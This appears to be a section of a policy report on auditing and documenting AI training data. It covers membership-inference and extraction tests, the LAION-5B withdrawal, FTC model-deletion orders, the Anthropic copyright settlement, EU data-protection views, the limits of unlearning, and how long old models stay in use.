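Fingerprinting the Pile, a public corpus of more than 800 gigabytes, took about 12 hours on one large computer. The fingerprint was 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus. A novelist could use such a tool to check whether a collection contains their book, even if the collection is too small for the EU template to require developers to name it. The method finds only exact matches and doesn't show where the developer got the text. The fingerprint also has to be made before anyone deletes the files.

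### Testing a model for its training data

If the files are gone, the model may be the only evidence left. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text based on what comes before it, and training on a document slightly raises the average probability for that document. A membership test checks for this rise by comparing suspected training text with similar text that the developer cannot have used. Most tests need the exact probabilities. Anyone can compute these if the developer has released the weights, but many commercial services do not provide them.

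It is difficult to test whether a model trained on a document because some text is easy to predict even without training on it. A model may predict a rental contract it has never seen better than a poem it has trained on. The effect of training is usually small compared with these differences between documents.

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer trained on its 2019 archive. It also has articles from the same months that it never put online. Training has raised the average score of the archive articles by 0.1 standard deviations, so the standardised difference d is 0.1. With n articles in each group, the expected test statistic is

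z = d × √(n/2).

A z above about 1.64 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

| Articles in each group | Expected z | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | Almost no evidence |
| 100 | 0.7 | Easily due to chance |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | Fairly good evidence |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | Overwhelming, if the groups are comparable |

If one article were drawn from each group, the archive article would have the higher score only about 53% of the time. Averages over 1,000 articles per group are precise enough to detect the difference, though z would still vary from sample to sample and would exceed 1.64 in about 70% of them.

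Suppose the newspaper has no unpublished articles and uses ones from 2024 instead. These mention people, products and events absent from the model's training data, so the model predicts them slightly less well. If that alone creates a difference of 0.1, the test gives the same z of 2.2 even if the developer never used the archive. More articles make the error worse. With 10,000 in each group, z reaches 7.1, and the newspaper would be almost certain that the developer had used its archive, even though it hadn't.

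This mistake affected much of the early research. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Where earlier tests had seemed to work, the training and comparison texts often came from different periods. In other studies, simple classifiers that did not use the model at all could tell the two sets of texts apart better than the published tests.

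*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by using a version of a model saved partway through training. Text used before that point is training data and text scheduled for later is not, but both come from the same shuffled corpus. On models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no test did significantly better than chance.

### Testing whole collections

Because single documents reveal so little, researchers have concentrated on whole datasets. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested 25 models for benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. The three methods they tried gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%.

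The method closest to the newspaper example worked well when the comparison set came from the same source as the text being tested. On two parts of the Pile, discussions from Hacker News and Stack Exchange, it was right in all 16 evaluations. But it gave false positives when the two sets differed, as even the official training and test sets of one benchmark can.

A second method generates comparison text when none is available. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that this text must come from the same distribution as the suspected text, and that even held-out blog posts can differ enough for the test to indicate wrongly that a developer trained on the suspected text. The method therefore trains a small model to imitate the suspected documents. Zarzecki and colleagues found that 2,000 documents, a typical benchmark size, were too few to produce convincing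 imitations.

The third method gives the model another example from the same dataset and checks whether its predictions improve, as they usually do if the dataset is new to the model. This method could not distinguish the half of a dataset used in training from the half kept back. The researchers concluded that provenance records remain the most reliable basis for such claims, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

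*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a test for services that return only text. The test briefly trains the model on some of the suspected data and measures how its answers change. This could extend testing to commercial models that customers can fine-tune, but the test still needs comparison text that comes from the same source and that the developer did not use.

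### One document or thirteen

The tests work better if the auditor has a reference model, a similar model trained without the suspected text. Training on a contract is a more likely explanation when only the suspect model predicts it well, because a contract that both models predict well is simply easy to predict.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models of up to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. The AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where 0.5 is the result expected by chance.

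Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, designed the best-controlled experiment so far. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose training data and data order have been published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training, adding one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. Their reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data without the added documents.

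Even with this nearly perfect reference, AUC was 0.77 for documents that the model had seen once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the training documents, and an improved version identified 8.8%. If an auditor used the original test to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the corpus, it would flag about eight of the 200 and about 1,000 of the others.

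Training was much easier to detect in groups of documents. The training document had gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, and the standardised difference within pairs was 0.71, far above the 0.1 in the newspaper example. With a difference that large, 13 pairs are enough to detect training four times out of five.

The result depends on what the auditor has to work with:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
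|---|---|---|
| Same training run without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Published version from before the last stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |

An outsider needs the training recipe and nearly all of the training data to build a good reference. Undocumented models lack these records, so the best version of the test is available mainly for documented models, which don't need it.

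Banaei and colleagues also found that training a model on some documents makes similar ones easier for it to predict. Most of the inserted documents were scientific papers, and the model became better at predicting papers it had never seen too. On average, that indirect gain was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. A physicist who compared their own articles with text from another field could therefore seem to prove that a developer had used those articles when it had used only physics papers by other people.

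Evidence that a model trained on a document is stronger if the model saw the document repeatedly, and it fades with further training. The test caught 6% of papers that the model had seen once, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times, though each figure comes from a small sample. Documents from the early part of the final stage kept at most 21% of their original effect. OLMo had trained on 4 trillion tokens before that stage, and a single document from that earlier training has probably left even fainter traces. The later training that turned the model into a chatbot weakened the evidence less, leaving 89% of the average difference.

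### Books inside open models

Extraction gives much stronger evidence than comparing averages. A researcher gives the model a passage from a document and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have used.

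The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But passages extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out almost the entire book from a few opening words. No model had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Models memorised popular books the most, probably because copies and quotations are all over the web.

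To check for coincidence, the team also tested passages from books published after Llama was trained. None came close to the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations.

Shorter matches are less convincing evidence that a model was trained on a passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a larger OLMo 2 model the start of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some written later. The model correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, and the rate for the later ones was about a quarter of that. Many correct short completions are therefore good guesses. At 50 tokens, the model correctly completed 0.7% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones.

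The same study compared books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors. A passage from the older book counted as memorised if the model was more likely to generate it than any passage from the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. Most of this text would never appear in practice, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

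The comparison books came from a later period, which would spoil an ordinary membership test. The mismatch matters less here because the differences are so large. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised when Cooper and colleagues raised the threshold 100,000-fold, and a change of period can hardly explain a gap of that size. Passages close to the original threshold are weaker evidence.

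Extraction can support an author's claim that a developer used a book, but a failed extraction is not evidence that the developer left the book out. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3 too, and the researchers found effectively no trace of it in the model.

Extracting a passage from a model also does not show which source the model learned it from. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could complete a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from websites. Similarly, a memorised novel could have come from Books3, a licensed copy or thousands of fan pages.

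### Which questions remain answerable

What an auditor can still find out depends mainly on what has survived:

| Datasheet question | The files survive | Papers and web pages survive | Only the model survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the corpus include this text? | Yes | If someone named the source | Sometimes yes, never a firm no |
| How large is it, and how much is duplicated? | Yes | As reported | No |
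| Which genres, topics and languages does it contain? | Yes | Roughly | Only hints |
| What licences apply? | Only notices within the text | Often, after checking by hand | No |
| When did the collection take place? | Rough limits | Sometimes | At best, that it continued past a certain date |
| What did the developer filter out? | Rarely | If someone described it | No |
| Who collected it, and who paid? | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
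| Did the authors consent, and on what terms? | Only notices within the text | Sometimes, from contracts or interviews | No |

A regulator can therefore expect a detailed description of an old model's training data if the developer still has the files. If the files are gone, tests on the model can check particular claims. For example, they might show that a developer used a collection of popular novels despite its denial. They can't produce a list of the rest of the corpus, because an auditor has to suspect a text before testing for it.

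Better tests on a model will never show whether authors consented to the use of their work or on what terms it was collected. Suppose two developers train on the same file of novels with the same settings, but one paid the authors for a licence and the other downloaded the file from a pirate site. The two sets of weights could be identical, so no test could tell them apart. The difference exists only in contracts, emails and people's memories, so lawmakers who want this information have to get it from the developer or the authors while they still have it.

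## Datasets withdrawn after models were trained on them

Some old corpora contain material that nobody should have collected, which is a worse problem than missing records. The owner may withdraw such a corpus, or a court or regulator may order it destroyed, often after developers have trained models on it. The best-documented withdrawal is LAION-5B, which developers used to train several well-known image generators.

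### How researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION is a nonprofit that publishes open datasets for AI research. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a collection of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, 2.32 billion of them with English text. The dataset contained only the captions, links to the images and some automatically generated scores, so developers had to download the images themselves. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* calculates that someone who looked at one image a second in a normal working week would need 781 years to see them all. LAION relied on software filters to remove illegal content.

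In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the filters had missed images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the dataset's images with databases of known abuse material, and used image-analysis software to find further candidates. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008.

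The search was possible because LAION had published its links. Outsiders could not have run the same search on a company's private corpus, so the finding doesn't show that LAION-5B was worse than the datasets behind closed models. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of a wider problem in which developers lack clear records of their training material or don't share them.

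LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in their datasets as early as 2021.

### The cleaned version

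LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and about 3,000 more from Thiel. LAION also had hashes of its own images, computed in early 2023 so that developers could tell whether someone had since replaced the image at a link. By comparing the lists, LAION could remove matching entries without opening any suspect links.

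The three sources produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, for a total of 2,861. LAION removed only 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlapped. The removed links included all 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed. As a precaution, LAION then removed tens of millions of entries that its filters had flagged as risky. It also deleted links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. The new dataset has about 5.53 billion pairs.

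LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse material, because many of the links are probably dead. The bound applies only to material the child-protection organisations already knew about. LAION matched exact hashes, which change when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and no list of known images can identify a new one. LAION concluded that filters alone can't guarantee a clean web dataset and recommended that other developers use the organisations' lists.

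### What happened to models trained on the original

LAION could replace its list of links, but that did not change the models already trained on the images. The best-known is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022 with computing power from Stability AI. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, a copy of the model's documentation, names a part of LAION-5B as the training data. Because of that entry, people could connect the model to the Stanford findings at once. If the entry had been as vague as "publicly available images", they would have had to guess.

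Thiel recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Fortune (2023) reported that anyone who had built another training set from LAION-5B was also advised to delete that set or have an intermediary clean it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset used to train it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites a count of more than 6 million downloads in one month of summer 2024. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of people was certainly smaller. David Evan Harris and Dave Willner, who wrote the essay, had been asking the companies involved why the model was still available. In late August 2024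 it disappeared from Hugging Face, which denied removing it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that the questions had some effect, but Runway did not confirm this.

Other pages hosting the model stayed up after one was removed, and Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) found no sign that other sites had taken similar action. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, told Harris and Willner that it had no knowledge of the model's training data, although the model's documentation named that data. Users also put copies back on Hugging Face, in at least one case to test old software.

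### Why nobody can recall an open model

Deleting a corpus doesn't stop people from using the models trained on it, because a model needs only its weights to run. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off for everyone, but it can't do this to copies that people have downloaded. REACH can cut off a chemical's supply by barring its makers from selling it, but a model file isn't used up, and anyone who has one can copy it.

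A hosting site can delete its own page and block exact copies by comparing hashes, but it cannot delete files from users' computers. Even a small change to a file gives it a different hash, so the block misses it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, users organised to download the models and upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

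Derived models are even harder to withdraw. Civitai offered hundreds based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly made by hobbyists and informal groups, many of whom may never have heard of LAION-5B. The derived models' weights differ from the original's, so a search for exact copies misses them. Thorn wants hosting sites to remove these models too, and to accept replacements only after someone has rebuilt them without the illegal images.

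Withdrawing a model still makes it harder to find, stops well-known companies from lending it respectability and steers new projects towards alternatives. It also matters to victims that businesses stop distributing a product built partly from images of their abuse. However, rebuilding the model without those images may change its abilities less than people expect. According to the Stanford report, the illegal images probably influenced the models, but not necessarily by much, since a model can combine things it has learned from lawful pictures. A developer with a clean corpus may therefore still need safeguards on what the model produces.

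### American orders to delete models

Regulators have gone further when one company controlled both the data and the models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to destroy algorithms along with the data used to develop them.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of images of faces from users' photos and combined them with images from public datasets to build four datasets for developing facial recognition. It used the technology in the app and in services it sold to businesses. For part of that time, it told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

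Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial measurements it had taken without users' consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). Everalbum therefore could not keep a model by showing that most of the faces came from public datasets. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* adds that the company had to file a compliance report after a year and that the FTC said it would publish the report.

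The second case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. A settlement that a federal court approved in March 2022 required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the FTC had never before required the destruction of algorithms under the children's privacy law. The companies had 90 days to destroy the algorithms and confirm under penalty of perjury that they had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

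FTC orders to delete models take away what the company gained from the data, which a fine may not do. They depend on the company knowing which models it trained on which data. Everalbum could trace its facial recognition to four datasets. A company that had mixed the same photos into a large corpus without keeping records might not be able to say which models to delete, and the FTC would have trouble checking its answer.

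The "in whole or in part" rule suits a small model with one purpose. It would be very harsh on a general-purpose model if one unlawful source supplied a millionth of the corpus, because the developer would lose everything the model had learned from the rest, and customers would lose the product. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose such an order on a developer that contested it.

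### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in a settlement with the largest known copyright payment in US history and no change to any model. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training AI on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (AP, 2026). The settlement dealt with that acquisition.

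On July 20, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement that requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, before lawyers' fees and costs are deducted (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The court put the payment at roughly $3,000 a book, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April, authors and publishers had filed claims for 91.3% of the books. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) lists four instalments, two of $300 million followed by two of $450 million, with the last due in September 2027.

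Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originated from them. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies. According to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), the company must destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment, or of the end of any duty to preserve evidence for litigation, and certify in writing that it has done so.

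The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete, retrain or modify a model. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from one of the firms representing the authors, says Anthropic certified that it had used no material from the two collections in any commercial model. AP, however, says the pirated books were used to train Claude. The certification does not rule out their use in models that Anthropic trained for research and never released, and outsiders have no training records to check it against.

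The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They kept any claims over what its models produce, so an author could still sue if a Claude model reproduced one of the books. They also kept any claims over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward, and Anthropic received no licence for future training.

Alsup's ruling that the training itself was lawful largely explains why the models did not have to be destroyed. The FTC, by contrast, treated the models in its cases as products of the violation.

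### Europe's opinion on models built from unlawful data

European data protection law could apply to the models themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 in response to questions from the Irish regulator. One was whether a developer's unlawful use of personal data in training makes later use of the model unlawful too.

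Suppose a company copies posts from a patients' forum without a valid legal basis and trains a model on them. The opinion sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | Applied to the forum posts | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| The model retains personal data, and the same company uses it | The company launches its own health chatbot | The regulator decides case by case, considering whether training and use have separate purposes |
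| The model retains personal data, and another organisation uses it | A hospital buys the model | The hospital must make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it unlawfully |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | Nobody can realistically get patients' data out of the model | The earlier violation does not affect later use of the model |

In the first scenario, the company might argue that it has a "legitimate interest" in running the chatbot, a legal ground that requires weighing its interests against the patients'. The regulator should then count the unlawful training against the company. In the second, the hospital should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a violation. The higher the risk to patients, the more thorough the check should be. In the third, data protection law still applies to any new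 personal data, such as what patients type into the chatbot.

In the third scenario, the regulator can still punish the original violation after a developer copies the posts, trains an anonymous model on them, deletes the posts and keeps the benefit. It can impose a fine, restrict the processing for a time or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, as long as this is proportionate.

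Anonymity is also hard to establish. The chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set, whether by extraction or through ordinary questions, has to be insignificant, taking into account every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. Researchers have extracted most of a novel from an open model, so a developer can't just assert that its model holds no personal data. The regulator will want to see documentation of how the developer kept personal data from being obtained from the model. If the regulator can't confirm the claim of anonymity from the documents, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

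This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the opinion has no exemption for old models. A provider might therefore report missing records to the AI Office under the stated-gap clause, only for the same gap to undermine its defence before a privacy regulator. The hospital's duty to check could matter even more in practice, because customers who need to ask where the data came from have a reason to prefer documented models of any age. The opinion guides regulators and does not itself order anyone to delete a model, so its effect depends on how the national authorities apply it.

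### What unlearning achieves

A regulator would have an easier choice if developers could remove the unlawful data from a model and keep the rest. Unlearning aims to produce the model the developer would have obtained by training without that data. Retraining from scratch on a cleaned corpus achieves this exactly, but takes about as much computation as the original training. Approximate methods adjust the trained model's weights. A typical method makes the unwanted text less probable while continuing to train the model on other text to preserve its general abilities.

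In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a language model forget part of its training data, using models with 7 billion parameters that had trained on *Harry Potter* books or news articles. Most of the methods reduced, to varying degrees, both word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content. But with all except one, tests could still find substantial evidence that the text had been in the training data. Many methods also damaged the model's general abilities. They worked poorly for large removals and for successive requests, and a regulator dealing with hundreds of thousands of books would face both problems.

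Text that a model seems to have unlearned can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening when a model's weights are rounded to fewer digits, which people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. After unlearning with methods designed to protect general abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding to 4 bits per weight raised that to 83%. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding often gives the same value as it would have before the unlearning.

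Further training can also make a model reproduce deleted text, even when the new training data doesn't include that text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an "unlearned" model on general encyclopedia-style information about *Harry Potter*, and it then produced memorised passages from the books again.

Unlearning therefore works best as one of several safeguards in a model that the developer runs itself, where it can control how customers use the model, filter its answers and check whether the text returns. Unlearning offers much less protection in an open model, because any user can round the weights or train them further, which may bring the text back, and people who downloaded the earlier version still have it. These experiments tested language models, and methods for image generators may perform differently, but earlier copies are a problem for any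 model whose weights have been published.

Most unlearning methods need a copy of the text that the model is meant to unlearn. If a court orders a developer to destroy its copies first, the developer may be unable to attempt unlearning or to test whether it worked.

### Evidence that disappears with the data

Destroying a corpus makes it harder to document the models trained on it, because tests on a finished model can't reconstruct the whole corpus. If the University of Toronto had properly deleted the BookCorpus files, Bandy and Vincent could not have written most of their datasheet.

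LAION-5B was partly lost. The documentation of Stable Diffusion 1.5 directs readers to an online tool for searching the training data, so that they can check whether the model has copied an existing picture. Such a tool needs access to the dataset. Re-LAION-5B retains about 94% of the original pairs and adds no new ones, so it is a reasonable substitute for many purposes, but a poor one for studying what the filters removed, which may be what a researcher wants to know about a model trained on the original.

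The Anthropic settlement creates a different difficulty because the files it requires Anthropic to destroy may be the best evidence that the company ever had the books left off the settlement's list. Authors of those books keep all their claims. The list covers far fewer books than the millions Anthropic downloaded, because each listed book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Preservation duties in other lawsuits could delay the destruction, but an author who sues after those duties end may find nothing left to inspect.

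Lieff Cabraser points out that the lawsuit first made Anthropic's use of the pirate sites public. The lawsuit also produced a lasting record, a list of 482,460 works that anyone can consult. This list is more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published under California's disclosure law. It identifies the copies Anthropic acquired but doesn't show which of them Anthropic used to train which model.

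### Restricted archives

A court or regulator can reduce the loss by requiring the developer to make a record before destroying the dataset. The simplest record contains none of the original material, only the sources, dates and number of items, the name of every model trained on them, and hashes of the files. LAION's experience supports keeping hashes, since it could clean its dataset only because it had computed them a year earlier for another reason. For text, a searchable fingerprint like the one Marone and Van Durme built for the Pile would let authors look for their own work after the files are gone.

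Some questions can only be answered with the files themselves. A restricted archive would hold a sealed copy, let approved researchers or court experts search it, and log what they did. The developer should not run the archive, because it would then keep the data it was supposed to give up. LAION suggests a milder arrangement, in which owners of old copies kept in "safe vaults" can compare them with the new version and remove the difference. The difference contains millions of harmless entries, which hide the few illegal ones from anyone looking for them. LAION restricts access to Re-LAION-5B only by asking users to state their affiliation and accept its terms, which would be far too weak for illegal or private material.

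What an archive can safely hold depends on why the corpus had to go:

| Reason for withdrawal | What to keep | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Images of child abuse | Hashes, counts and the names of models trained on the dataset | Child-protection organisations, with the names of the models public |
| Pirated books | A list of titles, a searchable fingerprint and perhaps sealed files | A custodian appointed by the court |
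| Personal data collected unlawfully | The types of data, the number of people and the names of the models | The regulator |

Keeping abuse images for AI research would continue the harm to the victims, and possessing them is a crime. Child-protection organisations already have the hashes they need. The children who used Kurbo would gain nothing from an archive of their weight and eating habits, and a leak could hurt them. A short description of each dataset and a list of affected models would preserve most of what the public needs to know.

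The case for keeping the full files is strongest for books, because the main harm is financial and a sealed copy does not compete with sales. Authors may still object to anyone storing pirated copies of their work, and a custodian would cost money and could be hacked. A time limit would partly address the objection. Once the period for bringing copyright claims had passed and the developer had documented the affected models, the custodian could destroy the files and keep only the list and the fingerprint.

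## Comparing the cases: what carries over from chemicals to data

Any law on old chemicals or old models has to separate old from new, decide who produces the evidence, deal with missing information and end the special treatment at some point. The five laws do this in different ways:

| Law | What counts as old | Who must produce the evidence | If information is missing | What ends the special treatment |
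|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | Chemicals on EPA's inventory | EPA, even to order a test | Sales continue | An EPA rule on that chemical |
| TSCA after 2016 | Chemicals on the same inventory | EPA, which can now order tests more easily | The chemical may rank as high priority, but sales continue | An EPA rule on that chemical |
| REACH | Mainly substances on sale by September 1981 | Companies supply data; authorities must justify a restriction | The company must fill the gap or justify it | Deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, by tonnage |
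| EU AI Act, for models | Models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 | The provider | The provider may state the gap and justify it | August 2, 2027 |
| AB 2013 | Systems released before 2022 | The developer | The law has no provision for this | A substantial modification |

Both versions of TSCA make EPA choose a chemical and build a case against it. REACH and the two AI laws instead set a deadline for the owner to file documentation. This difference explains much of the gap between EPA's 23 evaluations in ten years and the more than 21,000 substances registered under REACH. But a filing duty doesn't ensure quality, and the early AI summaries are as uneven as the REACH dossiers.

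The AI laws left out two useful parts of the chemicals laws. TSCA and REACH both began with a list of what was on the market. Neither the EU nor California drew up a list of older models, so outside researchers have to search for the ones that should have documentation. REACH also made market access depend on filing, whereas an AI provider that publishes nothing can keep its model on the market until a regulator acts.

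### Tests can wait, but records can't

REACH could give small producers 11 years, from 2007 to 2018, to test a solvent because its toxicity would not change in that time, although people were exposed in the meantime. A dataset's provenance is a historical fact, so establishing it depends on surviving records and on the people who chose which websites to crawl. Over 11 years, staff leave, companies close and old storage gets cleared.

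A documentation law therefore needs an early date for preserving records and can set a later one for publishing them. California's statute sets only a publication date. The European Commission's "best efforts" condition may discourage a provider from deleting old logs before August 2027, but it does not expressly forbid the deletion.

The chemicals comparison works better for a model's behaviour. As long as the weights exist, a laboratory can measure how often a model reproduces copyrighted text or reveals personal data, and repeat the test years later.

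### Closed models retire within a few years

Old chemicals often stay on sale for decades. Commercial AI models do not, as the shutdown schedule that OpenAI publishes for its programming interface shows:

| Model | Date of the version | Planned shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
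| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |

The first three came out before the AI Act's cut-off and will be shut down before its deadline for old models. It is unclear under the Act whether a retired model needs a summary. If it doesn't, the two-year transition in effect exempts these three permanently. However, OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a model could remain in private use.

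Researchers' use of a model also declines sooner than it used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used a model to produce a result. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 after about 18 months. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and finds that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later release year. At that rate, a model lasts less than half as long as one released three years earlier (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). The estimate leaves out models whose use was still rising, so the true lifespans may be longer.

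Retired models still matter to people who relied on them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% had used at least one that its provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, all of these closed models had been shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service. A short record of a retired model's training data would at least help readers judge whether it included the test questions. The papers' own documentation was also poor, with only 14% of mentions of closed models giving the exact version.

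### Old open models stay in circulation

Open models are harder to retire because users have their own copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 58.7 million downloads for one version of Mistral 7B and 31.2 million for Llama 2 7B, both from 2023. These are lifetime totals up to May 2026, so they don't show how many people still use the models. Recent downloads are a better indication of current demand, and Hugging Face lists about 23,800 for StarCoder, a programming model from 2023.

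Even recent download counts can be a misleading measure of how much a model is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share of raw downloads on Hugging Face, and attributed this to outdated software that fetches them automatically. One popular program for running models downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test the program. Download counts can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may count as a single download.

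Internet scans provide evidence that doesn't depend on download counts. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched every day for a year for publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models. Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. Among servers with any of five known security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90%, depending on the flaw, were updated to a fixed version at the same address. Careful operators don't leave such servers open to the public, so these figures probably overstate neglect among operators as a whole. But if so few operators install a security fix, few would probably respond to a notice asking them to replace a model because of its training data.

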